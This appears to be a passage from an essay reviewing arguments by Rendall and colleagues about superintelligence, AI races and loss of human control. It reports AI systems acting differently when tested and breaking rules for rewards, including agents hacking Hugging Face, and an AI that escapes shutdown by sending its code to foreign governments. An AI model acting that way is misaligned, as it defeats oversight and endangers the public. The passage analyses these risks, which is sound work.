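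The developer may also build a superintelligence that obeys neither its owners nor the government. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the international system, which has no ruler, with a hierarchy. But if the superintelligence escaped human control, it could end up at the top. They explain that success in training does not rule this out, because training rewards a system for what it does without revealing why it does it, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested, and some behave differently as a result. Rendall and colleagues also cite evidence that systems knowingly break rules to obtain rewards, including an investigation of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

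That incident did not involve superintelligence, and breaking a rule during a test is far from taking over the world. Experts disagree about the larger danger. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. Fearon questions whether anyone can usefully analyse a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply, correctly, that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, though this does not show that the threat is probable.

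In their view, a race makes loss of control more likely because developers who expect the winner to dominate have less time for safety research and more reason to take risks. The risk would be greater for someone attempting a coup. They would have replaced their staff with AI to avoid depending on them, so few people would be left who could tell whether the AI was still obeying.

Even controlling the data centre might not be enough to keep a lead. Rendall and colleagues repeat a suggestion that an AI trying to avoid a shutdown could send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments, promising to help them dominate the world. The company would then lose its lead over its own government, and its country would lose its lead over other countries, even though no rival had caught up through its own research.
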